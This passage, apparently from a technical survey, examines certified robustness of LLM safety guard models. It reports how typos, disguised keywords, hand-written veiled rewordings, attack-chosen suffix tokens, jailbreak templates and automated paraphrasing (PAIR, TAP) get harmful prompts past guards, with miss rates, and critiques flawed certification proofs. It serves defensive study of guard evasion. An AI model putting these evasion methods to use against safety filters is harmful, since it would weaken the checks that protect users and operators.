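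Text normalisation can remove all of these invisible characters before the message reaches the guard. Visible noise, such as asterisks, is harder to remove safely, but in these experiments it also made the text harder for the language model to read.

### When one edit should change the label

The opposite problem occurs inside the radius, where some small edits should change the label, as the sentences about drinking water showed. "You should not give aspirin to a baby" is sound advice, but deleting "not" makes it dangerous, and that takes only one word edit, or four character edits. An extra zero changes a dose of 50 mg to 500 mg, and replacing one name can turn a harmless sentence into an accusation.

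Such pairs put a strict limit on what any correct guard can have certified. Suppose a harmful text and a safe one are D edits apart, and the guard labels both correctly. Let their certified radii be r₁ and r₂. If r₁ + r₂ were D or more, then some text on the shortest chain of edits between them would lie within r₁ of the harmful text and within r₂ of the safe one, and the guard would have to give it both labels. Therefore

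r₁ + r₂ ≤ D − 1.

For the aspirin sentences, D is 1 when measured in words, so both radii must be zero. When measured in characters, D is 4, so the radii can add up to at most 3. One-sided certificates don't avoid the problem, as the bath bomb question showed.

Researchers first demonstrated the problem on images. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) found that classifiers trained to ignore small changes were more likely than ordinary ones to miss changes that mattered. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered pictures by less than the certified radius of a provably robust model, but enough to change what people saw. The model still gave the original label, as its proof guaranteed, but that label was now wrong.

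*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) reports a similar effect in text. Training a model against small misleading edits can make it worse at noticing small edits that change the right answer. The paper tested this on deciding whether one sentence follows from another and whether two sentences mean the same thing. Both tasks depend on single words more than most moderation does.

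Some guard developers deliberately train guards to give different verdicts on similar prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes the predecessor of the guard discussed earlier, matches each category of harmful prompts with harmless ones that share its topic and alarming vocabulary, so that only the intent differs. Without these examples, a guard can score well by flagging every mention of firearms. Two matched prompts may be many edits apart, but if a guard classifies both correctly, its certified radius around each must be smaller than the number of edits between them.

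Guaranteeing that a label stays the same is a problem when a few character edits can change whether the text is harmful. If the harm runs through all 70 words of a message, hardly any five edits will make it harmless, so the label should stay the same. The problem arises with short texts, and with longer ones whose meaning depends on a negation, a name or a number.

### Small edits and rewording, measured on guard models

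Bassani and Sanchez (2025), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran the broadest test of both kinds of change in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. They tested 13 guards, and a general chat model under two different instructions, on 100 plainly unsafe prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts missed, both averaged over all 15 setups and for Llama Guard 3 8B, the most downloaded guard at the time.

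| Change to the prompt | Average of 15 models | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 |
| One typo in each keyword, of mixed kinds | 17 | 8 |
| One typo in each keyword, using the most effective of five kinds for each prompt | 31 | 20 |
| Keywords disguised, using the most effective of six ways for each prompt | 42 | 32 |
| Whole prompt reworded by hand in veiled language | 30 | 32 |
| One token added at the end, chosen by an attack program | 45 | 54 |
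| Four tokens added at the end, chosen the same way | 96 | 100 |

With one attempt per prompt, rewording did more harm than typos, 30% against 17%. An attacker who can try several kinds of typo does about as much harm as rewording. A program that searches for the most damaging token does more, although it changes almost nothing. But the comparison favors the small edits, because the program could use each guard's weights to guide its search, while Bassani and Sanchez wrote one veiled version of each prompt and didn't revise it when a guard caught it.

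Small edits are therefore a serious weakness of real guards, and a certificate could cover those that change only a word or two. But a guard with a perfect certificate against every small edit in the table would still have missed about 30% of the veiled prompts.

Four of the guards, all from IBM's Granite Guardian series, missed at most 5% of the unsafe prompts with typos. They also flagged 7% to 62% of safe prompts that had one typo per keyword, compared with 1% to 3% of the same prompts spelled correctly. Typos caused hardly any false alarms in the other models. Much of the Granite models' apparent robustness seems to come from treating bad spelling as a sign of harm.

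Accidental typos are a smaller problem for larger models. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested general decision models with 20% of the characters mistyped, and the share of flipped decisions fell from 16.0% for a model with 0.8 billion parameters to 6.0% for one with 9 billion. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) studied 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. Typos in the user's request raised the share of flipped verdicts by at most about one percentage point over a trivial change in spacing. Translating the request, which replaces nearly every word, raised it by up to 10.5 points. But the action being judged stayed the same, and the most accurate guard gave the same verdicts without the request. The result is reassuring about agent guards, but it doesn't carry over to a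 guard that judges the text an attacker has edited.

Ordinary typos can also make a guard less reliable when it is a probe, like the first stage of Anthropic's 2026 system. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) made an average of 3.3 character edits per message, mostly near the end, such as hitting a neighbouring key or using the wrong punctuation. They tested a probe that read Llama 3.1's internal values at the last token, with the threshold set so that 1% of harmless messages caused false alarms. The edits reduced the share of malicious messages it caught from 97.4% to 85.4%. Because the disturbance from a typo fades within about ten tokens, they appended a short fixed text to each message and had the probe read at the end of that text. This cut the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.6, while training the probe on altered messages left a loss of 3.7. Appending the text takes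 little compute and works well on average, but it does not protect against edits chosen to defeat it.

The most detailed measurements of the effect of rewording are of guards that check a chatbot's replies. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model rephrase each reply and kept the versions the model judged equivalent. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Across the six guards tested, between 36% and 75% of the replies confidently labelled unsafe had at least one rephrasing labelled safe, while less than 1% of replies flipped from confidently safe to unsafe.

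The first range is uncertain. Many percentages are round fractions, which suggests that few replies fell into the confidently unsafe group. The language model's judgement of equivalence was also imperfect. Human ratings supported only 64% of the pairs it accepted from a standard set of sentence pairs, although stricter filtering raised this share. In one published example, "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" becomes "They should go back to their own country", and a guard may be right to score the second as less safe.

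Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give all versions of a reply the same score. When they used the average score as the target, the guards became consistent partly by calling more replies safe, and their accuracy fell. They did better with a target that leans towards "unsafe" when only a few versions look much safer than the rest. The flip rate, averaged over confident and borderline replies, fell from 28–51% to 7–25%, and accuracy on a separate benchmark rose for five of the six guards. With styles that were absent from training, such as pirate talk, confidently unsafe replies flipped less often than before for all six guards, but confidently safe ones flipped more often for three. The training makes rewording less effective on average but doesn't guarantee that a guard will withstand any particular rewording.

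Rewording has another advantage for the attacker, because it can affect the chatbot as well as the guard. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured how the same natural rewordings affected both, with the intent held fixed. The guards were weakest on the wordings that the chatbot was most willing to answer, apparently because both treat explicit language as a sign of harm. A token chosen to fool the guard is not particularly likely to make the chatbot comply, so an attacker would have to search for one that does both.

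### The best case for certificates

The strongest argument for certificates is the bottom row of the Joint Research Centre's table, where four added tokens got 96% of unsafe prompts past the average guard. The Granite Guardian models missed 93% to 100% of these prompts, even though they had seen suffixes from the same attack program during training. Erase-and-check needs only five runs of the guard to cover suffixes of up to four tokens. With the same guards and prompts, it would be guaranteed to miss no more than the 7% that the guards miss without an attack, as long as the added tokens don't merge with the end of the prompt. It would cause some extra false alarms, but the guarantee would still hold against a better program for finding such suffixes.

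Once small edits no longer work, attackers have to reword, which used to be hard to automate. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) argues that ordinary spammers and posters are more likely to use spelling tricks, because finding effective word substitutions requires knowledge of the classifier or unlimited access to its predictions. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues found that two leading synonym-swapping programs often changed the meaning, and that 38% of their changes introduced grammatical errors. Bassani and Sanchez wrote their veiled prompts by hand for a similar reason. Rewording has become easier because anyone can now ask a language model for a fluent paraphrase, and PAIR automated the whole search in 2023. An attacker who rewords a request still has to keep it precise enough to get a useful answer, which is less of a concern when adding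 a token or a typo.

Some attackers do start from a text the operator knows. Scams, spam and jailbreak prompts circulate as templates, and people who copy them often change only a few details. Bassani and Sanchez put their unsafe prompts into 84 published jailbreak templates. For nine of the 15 models, each prompt got through with at least one template. Once a guard learns to flag a template, a certificate guarantees that it will also flag copies with a few changed words.

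Certificates are best suited to spam, because the evidence that an email is spam is spread over the whole message. Spammers also have reasons to make few edits. Chen, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that spam gets a better response when it reads naturally. In a survey of 378 people, reported in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), readers tended to notice the changes that attack programs make.

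But the same property that makes spam easy to certify also makes it hard to disguise. In the 2022 experiments of Chen, Gao and colleagues, no attack flipped more than 2.2% of spam decisions, while the most effective one flipped 85.4% of decisions on tweets, which are too short for a large certified radius. This suggests that certificates are easiest to get for the texts that need them least. In the CERT-ED experiments, however, typos from DeepWordBug lowered an ordinary spam filter's accuracy from 98.0% to 80.2%. The same program flipped at most 0.1% of spam decisions in the 2022 experiments, so measured robustness can evidently depend heavily on how an attack is set up. A certificate covers every setup whose edits stay within its radius, so an operator who has one doesn't have to guess which setup a spammer will use.

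## Attempts to certify meaning instead of spelling

A proof about reworded text needs an exact rule for which texts it covers. Edit distance provides one because a program can compute it for any two texts. Nobody has found a comparable rule for "same meaning", so each method in this section uses a substitute that a computer can check.

### Why "same meaning" is hard to define

*Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) points out that researchers have no universally accepted definition of a paraphrase. Some definitions require the same meaning, some only a similar one, and some only that the two texts appear in similar contexts. *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022) lists a logical definition that requires each text to imply the other. This definition would exclude many rewordings an attacker might use, since a vaguer version of a request doesn't imply the original.

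People also disagree about whether particular pairs of texts mean the same thing. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), which looks for paraphrases in news interviews, collected 20 or 21 judgements on each pair in one set of texts because the usual one to five might not capture the variation. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, had two people rate 290 sentences alongside altered versions. The raters agreed moderately well on whether the meaning was the same. Their agreement score was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement, on whether the altered sentence still deserved its label, which matters more for a safety classifier. Both raters thought one pair was close in meaning but different in label. The original question was whether having emotions would make "you" a computer or a human. The altered version was about computers in general, so the user was no longer asking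 the chatbot what it was.

### Lists of paraphrases and regions of numbers

Synonym sets, covered earlier, are the simplest substitute, but a list of whole paraphrases allows more variety. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) certifies statements about a declared list and records the claim that its entries share a meaning as an assumption outside the proof. An operator can certify a guard on such a list by running it on every entry. The result is exact for the list but covers no other wording. Pinneri and Louizos tested guards on lists of this kind.

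Several teams try to cover wordings that nobody has listed by using the embedding of a whole text, which is a list of numbers that a model computes from it. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings close together, so a region around one embedding could stand for a meaning. Koomullil found that paraphrases stayed closer to the original than meaning-changing edits did for 98–100% of long paragraphs, but for only 20–30% of short queries.

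Casadio and colleagues drew boxes around sentence embeddings and tried to prove that a small classifier gives every point in a box the same label. The two tasks were recognising questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and recognising medical questions. The table shows the percentage of boxes for which the proof succeeded and the percentage of new variants of the sentences that fell inside any box.

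| Box | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical questions: proved | Medical questions: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow cube around each sentence | 88.67 | 1.95 | 97.86 | 0.09 |
| Cube ten times as wide | 0.00 | 38.47 | 5.00 | 28.49 |
| Box fitted to altered versions of each sentence | 1.80 | 47.67 | 50.09 | 28.74 |

The narrow cubes are easy to certify because they contain almost nothing. On the medical task, only 10 of 11,209 variants fell inside one. Fitting the boxes to real variants helped, and with special training and a better verifier, the team certified 88.41% of the fitted medical boxes. But the new variants came from the same sentences and were altered in similar ways, so a freely reworded question is less likely to fall inside a box.

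Casadio and colleagues call the problem the embedding gap. Most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any sentence, so people can't inspect a region to see which texts it covers. A region can also contain texts with a different meaning. When the team asked a language model to rephrase a question about whether the chatbot was human, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence falls inside the region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it.

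*Label Forensics* (2025) decodes each embedding point back into text before classifying it, which avoids points that correspond to no text. It estimates how far an embedding can move at random while a required share of the decoded texts, such as 70%, keep their label. This radius is estimated by sampling, and some texts within it may still change label.

### Enclosing known harmful texts

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) applies region-based certification to guard models. The team trained three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each, a transformer turns the text into a vector (a list of numbers), and a final layer turns that vector into a score. The team took the vectors of 10,000 harmful texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech, enclosed them in a region, and checked whether the final layer flags every point in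 it.

The final layer computes a weighted sum z of the vector's numbers, plus a constant b, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with a function that always rises. The point with the lowest z therefore also has the lowest score. In a box where the i-th number runs from lᵢ to uᵢ and has weight wᵢ, the lowest value is

lowest z = b + the sum over i of min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ).

This is the linear rule of interval bound propagation. It gave loose bounds for whole networks, but it is exact for a single layer because each number in the box can take its worst value independently of the others.

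Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, and the classifier flags a text if z is above zero. Three harmful texts with the vectors (1, 0), (2, 1.5) and (3, 3) have z values of 1, 1.5 and 2, so the classifier flags them all. The smallest upright box around them runs from 1 to 3 in x₁ and from 0 to 3 in x₂. Its lowest z is at the corner (1, 3), where z = 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so the box fails even though none of the texts is near that corner. The three points happen to lie on a straight line, and a thin box along that line would have a lowest z of 1 and pass. Kezins and colleagues therefore rotate their boxes to fit the data. They also tried sorting the vectors into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each.

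Their other kind of region is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points fitted to the vectors. A weighted sum of Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian, so z has a mean m and a standard deviation s that follow directly from the cloud. If t is the value of z at the threshold, the classifier flags a share

Φ((m − t)/s)

of the cloud, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With several clouds, the result is their weighted average.

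The table gives results at two thresholds. The standard threshold balances misses against false alarms, and the cautious one is low enough to flag all 100 harmful texts in a sample.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Harmful sample texts flagged | 86 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Single box | fails | fails | fails |
| Set of smaller boxes | fails | fails | fails |
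| Share of Gaussian region flagged | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Cautious threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Share of Gaussian region flagged | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Harmless sample texts flagged | 59 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful texts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The boxes fail at both thresholds because each single box, and at least one box in each set of smaller ones, contains a point that the classifier wouldn't flag. Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three classifiers have provable safety holes.

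### What the failed boxes show

The last row of the table is enough to explain why the single boxes failed. Each box encloses the vectors of all 10,000 texts, and every classifier scored at least one of those texts below both thresholds. Kezins and colleagues present the low-scoring texts as confirmation that the holes are real. The misses are real, but running each classifier on the 10,000 texts would have revealed that it missed some and shown which ones.

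The smaller boxes are harder to interpret. The clustering method can exclude outliers, so the missed texts may lie outside the boxes that failed. The unflagged points may be corners that match no text, as in the two-dimensional example. Llama-3.1-8B's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so a box around them has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ (about 10¹²³³) corners, and the worst corner combines the least favourable value of every number.

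Kezins and colleagues can't produce a text for any of these points, and they say that turning such a vector back into text is fundamentally impossible. That claim is too strong for vectors that come from real texts. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that in standard language models, two different prompts almost never have the same last vector. That vector therefore identifies its prompt in principle, but they leave to future work an efficient way to recover the prompt from it alone. Their recovery method needs the vectors at every position. Using those, Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2 in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). Neither result helps with a corner that no text produces, and almost every point in a box is one that no text produces, because there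 are only finitely many prompts of limited length.

Even a box that passed would guarantee little. The team built the boxes from 9,900 texts and tested how many of 100 new harmful texts they contained. The single box for Llama contained 23% of the new texts, and the smaller boxes contained at most 28%. GPT-2's single box contained 83%, but it also contained many harmless texts.

The team suggests that the larger model, Llama, spreads harmful texts over a much wider region, but most of the gap between the two models would appear even without that, because Llama's vectors contain more numbers. For any one number in the vector, a new text falls outside the range of 9,900 similar texts with probability 2/9,901. If the numbers were independent, a new text would be inside the range for all 4,096 of Llama's numbers about 44% of the time. For the 768 numbers of the standard small GPT-2, it would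 be inside 86% of the time, close to the measured 83%. Llama's measured share is below 44%, so its harmful texts may also be more scattered.

The Gaussian results depend on the shape of the cloud. They estimate the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, which the operator could also measure by counting. For BERT, the Gaussian estimate is 55%, but the classifier flagged 86 of the 100 sample texts. For Llama, the estimate is 80%, but the classifier flagged all 100. The small sample, and the team's use of the same kind of sample to set the thresholds, could explain these differences, but so could a poor fit of the bell curve. BERT's 100% at the cautious threshold is rounded, because one of the known harmful texts scored 0.070, below the threshold of 0.13. At that threshold, the classifier also flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts.

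The most serious limitation is that the proof covers only the final layer and doesn't limit where the transformer puts a reworded text. Finding out whether a text's vector lies in the region takes nearly the whole computation, and one more step gives the actual score, so the proof doesn't help the operator with texts that have already arrived. The operator also doesn't know whether the vector of a text not yet written will land in the region. A proof about meaning would have to connect the wording to the vector, which requires the transformer bounds that become too loose after a few layers.

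### CluCERT: voting on copies with similar words

Two recent smoothing methods also claim to certify meaning. They vote over altered copies, like random deletion, but try to keep the copies readable.

*CluCERT* first has a language model rank the words of a text by importance, then drops the least important ones. It makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text. Each copy keeps a random selection of the words and replaces the others with similar ones, mostly from WordNet, a database of synonyms. The method groups the copies by their embeddings, keeps only the largest group, and has a chat model label the copies in it. With ChatGPT-3.5, the average certified radius was 1.58 words on film-review sentences, 3.51 on AG-News and 1.16 on mathematical word problems. RanMASK, the method that blanks out words, averaged 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 on the same shortened texts.

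The radius is a Hamming distance from the shortened text, measured in words, so the certified set excludes any paraphrase with a different number of words. A radius of 1 would cover the paper's opening example, which replaces "thoughtful" with "polite" in a comment about an airline, but it would also cover replacing "thoughtful" with "insulting", which reverses the meaning. The synonyms determine what the copies look like but don't affect which texts the certificate covers.

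The proof also incorrectly assumes that the original and altered texts produce the same copy whenever none of the changed words are kept. The removed words are replaced with their synonyms, so the copy still depends on them. If "thoughtful" is changed to "insulting", for example, the original text's copies might contain "considerate" where the altered text's copies contain "offensive".

Another step needs a limit on how often the label can change when a copy keeps a changed word. In the worst case, it always changes. CluCERT instead uses the observed vote share, which assumes that whether a copy keeps a changed word is independent of the label it gets. An attacker would choose words for which this assumption is false. The bound also doesn't account for the possibility that changing a word could alter which words survive the first step and which copies form the largest group. Because of these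 gaps, the published radii are estimates rather than certificates.

The attack tests don't depend on the proof. When the chat model Vicuna was tested on AG-News, typos from DeepWordBug succeeded against CluCERT 26.9% of the time and against RanMASK 42.6% of the time.

### Hiding part of the user's message

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, describe a method they call certified semantic smoothing. They divide the input into a fixed part, which contains the system's instructions and formatting, and the user's message, which they call the semantic part. They then make copies of the input, each of which keeps the whole fixed part and a random selection of the message's tokens. They hide the other tokens by preventing the model from attending to them, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. They trained Llama-3-8B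 on messages with hidden tokens and took a majority vote across the copies on whether to refuse.

With 70% of the tokens kept, the success rate of the GCG attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The rate for TAP, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request, fell from 68.9% to 0.8%. The paper reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens in the GCG tests and a median of 8 for the same setting in another experiment.

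"Semantic" here refers to the part of the input that the sender controls. The paper's description of the attacker includes insertions and deletions, but the proof covers only substitutions. The radius is again a Hamming distance, now counted in tokens, so the certified set excludes most paraphrases and any added suffix.

The reported radii are also impossible. Let ρ be the share of copies in which all the changed tokens are hidden, and let s₁ and s₂ be the vote shares of the top label and the runner-up. The theorem requires s₁ − s₂ > 1 − 2ρ, but its proof arrives at

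s₁ − s₂ > 2(1 − ρ),

which is the condition from random deletion with ρ in place of pʳ. When copies keep 70% of the tokens, a single changed token is hidden in only 30% of them. The correct condition then requires a lead of more than 1.4, and even a unanimous vote has a lead of only 1. The other 70% of the copies show the token, which is enough to flip the vote.

The next table compares the reported median radii with the largest radius that the correct condition allows for a unanimous vote. The last column shows the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

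| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |

The mistaken condition doesn't explain the reported radii either. With 70% of the tokens kept, it would give a radius of at most 7 tokens at the paper's confidence level of 99.9%, even if all 100,000 copies agreed.

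The results against TAP are more relevant to rewording than the certificate is, because TAP changes whole sentences. They are evidence that the trained model resists such attacks, but the paper's figures call for some caution. The paper says it measures accuracy on harmless tasks with MMLU, but it reports 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another for the same setting.

### What a certificate of meaning would have to specify

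A useful certificate would need a membership rule that anyone can apply to a new text without consulting the guard. The rule could be a published list, a program that generates rewordings, or a judge, such as a fixed language model with a fixed instruction. The issuer would also have to measure how often the rule admits texts with the wrong label. Casadio and colleagues collected ratings of a language model's rewordings from two raters, who accepted the original label for 70% to 88% of them, depending on the rater and the task. If a set built around a harmful message contains that many doubtful texts, a guard that satisfies the certificate may have to flag some harmless ones.

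For a guard, it may be better to certify against the operator's policy than against meaning, since two requests can differ in meaning and be equally harmful. The rule would then have to determine whether a text breaks the policy, which is the guard's own task, and a judge that could do this reliably would make a better guard than the one under test.

The certificate would also have to state how much of what attackers write falls inside the set. Casadio and colleagues recommend that researchers report the share of new sentences that fall inside their regions, how often sentences of the wrong class fall inside, and the share of regions they can prove. On the first measure, the narrow medical cubes would score 0.09% instead of appearing almost perfect. The proof would also have to cover every step from the text to the label, including the transformer.

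A statistical guarantee could meet most of these requirements today. The operator chooses one paraphrasing program, draws 300 independent rewordings of a harmful message, and runs the guard on each. If the guard flags them all, the operator can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of the rewordings this program produces. This guarantee applies to the complete guard and to a precisely defined set of rewordings. But like ProxC's guarantee, it holds only on average, so an attacker can keep running the same program until a rewording gets through. It also doesn't cover attackers who use a different program.
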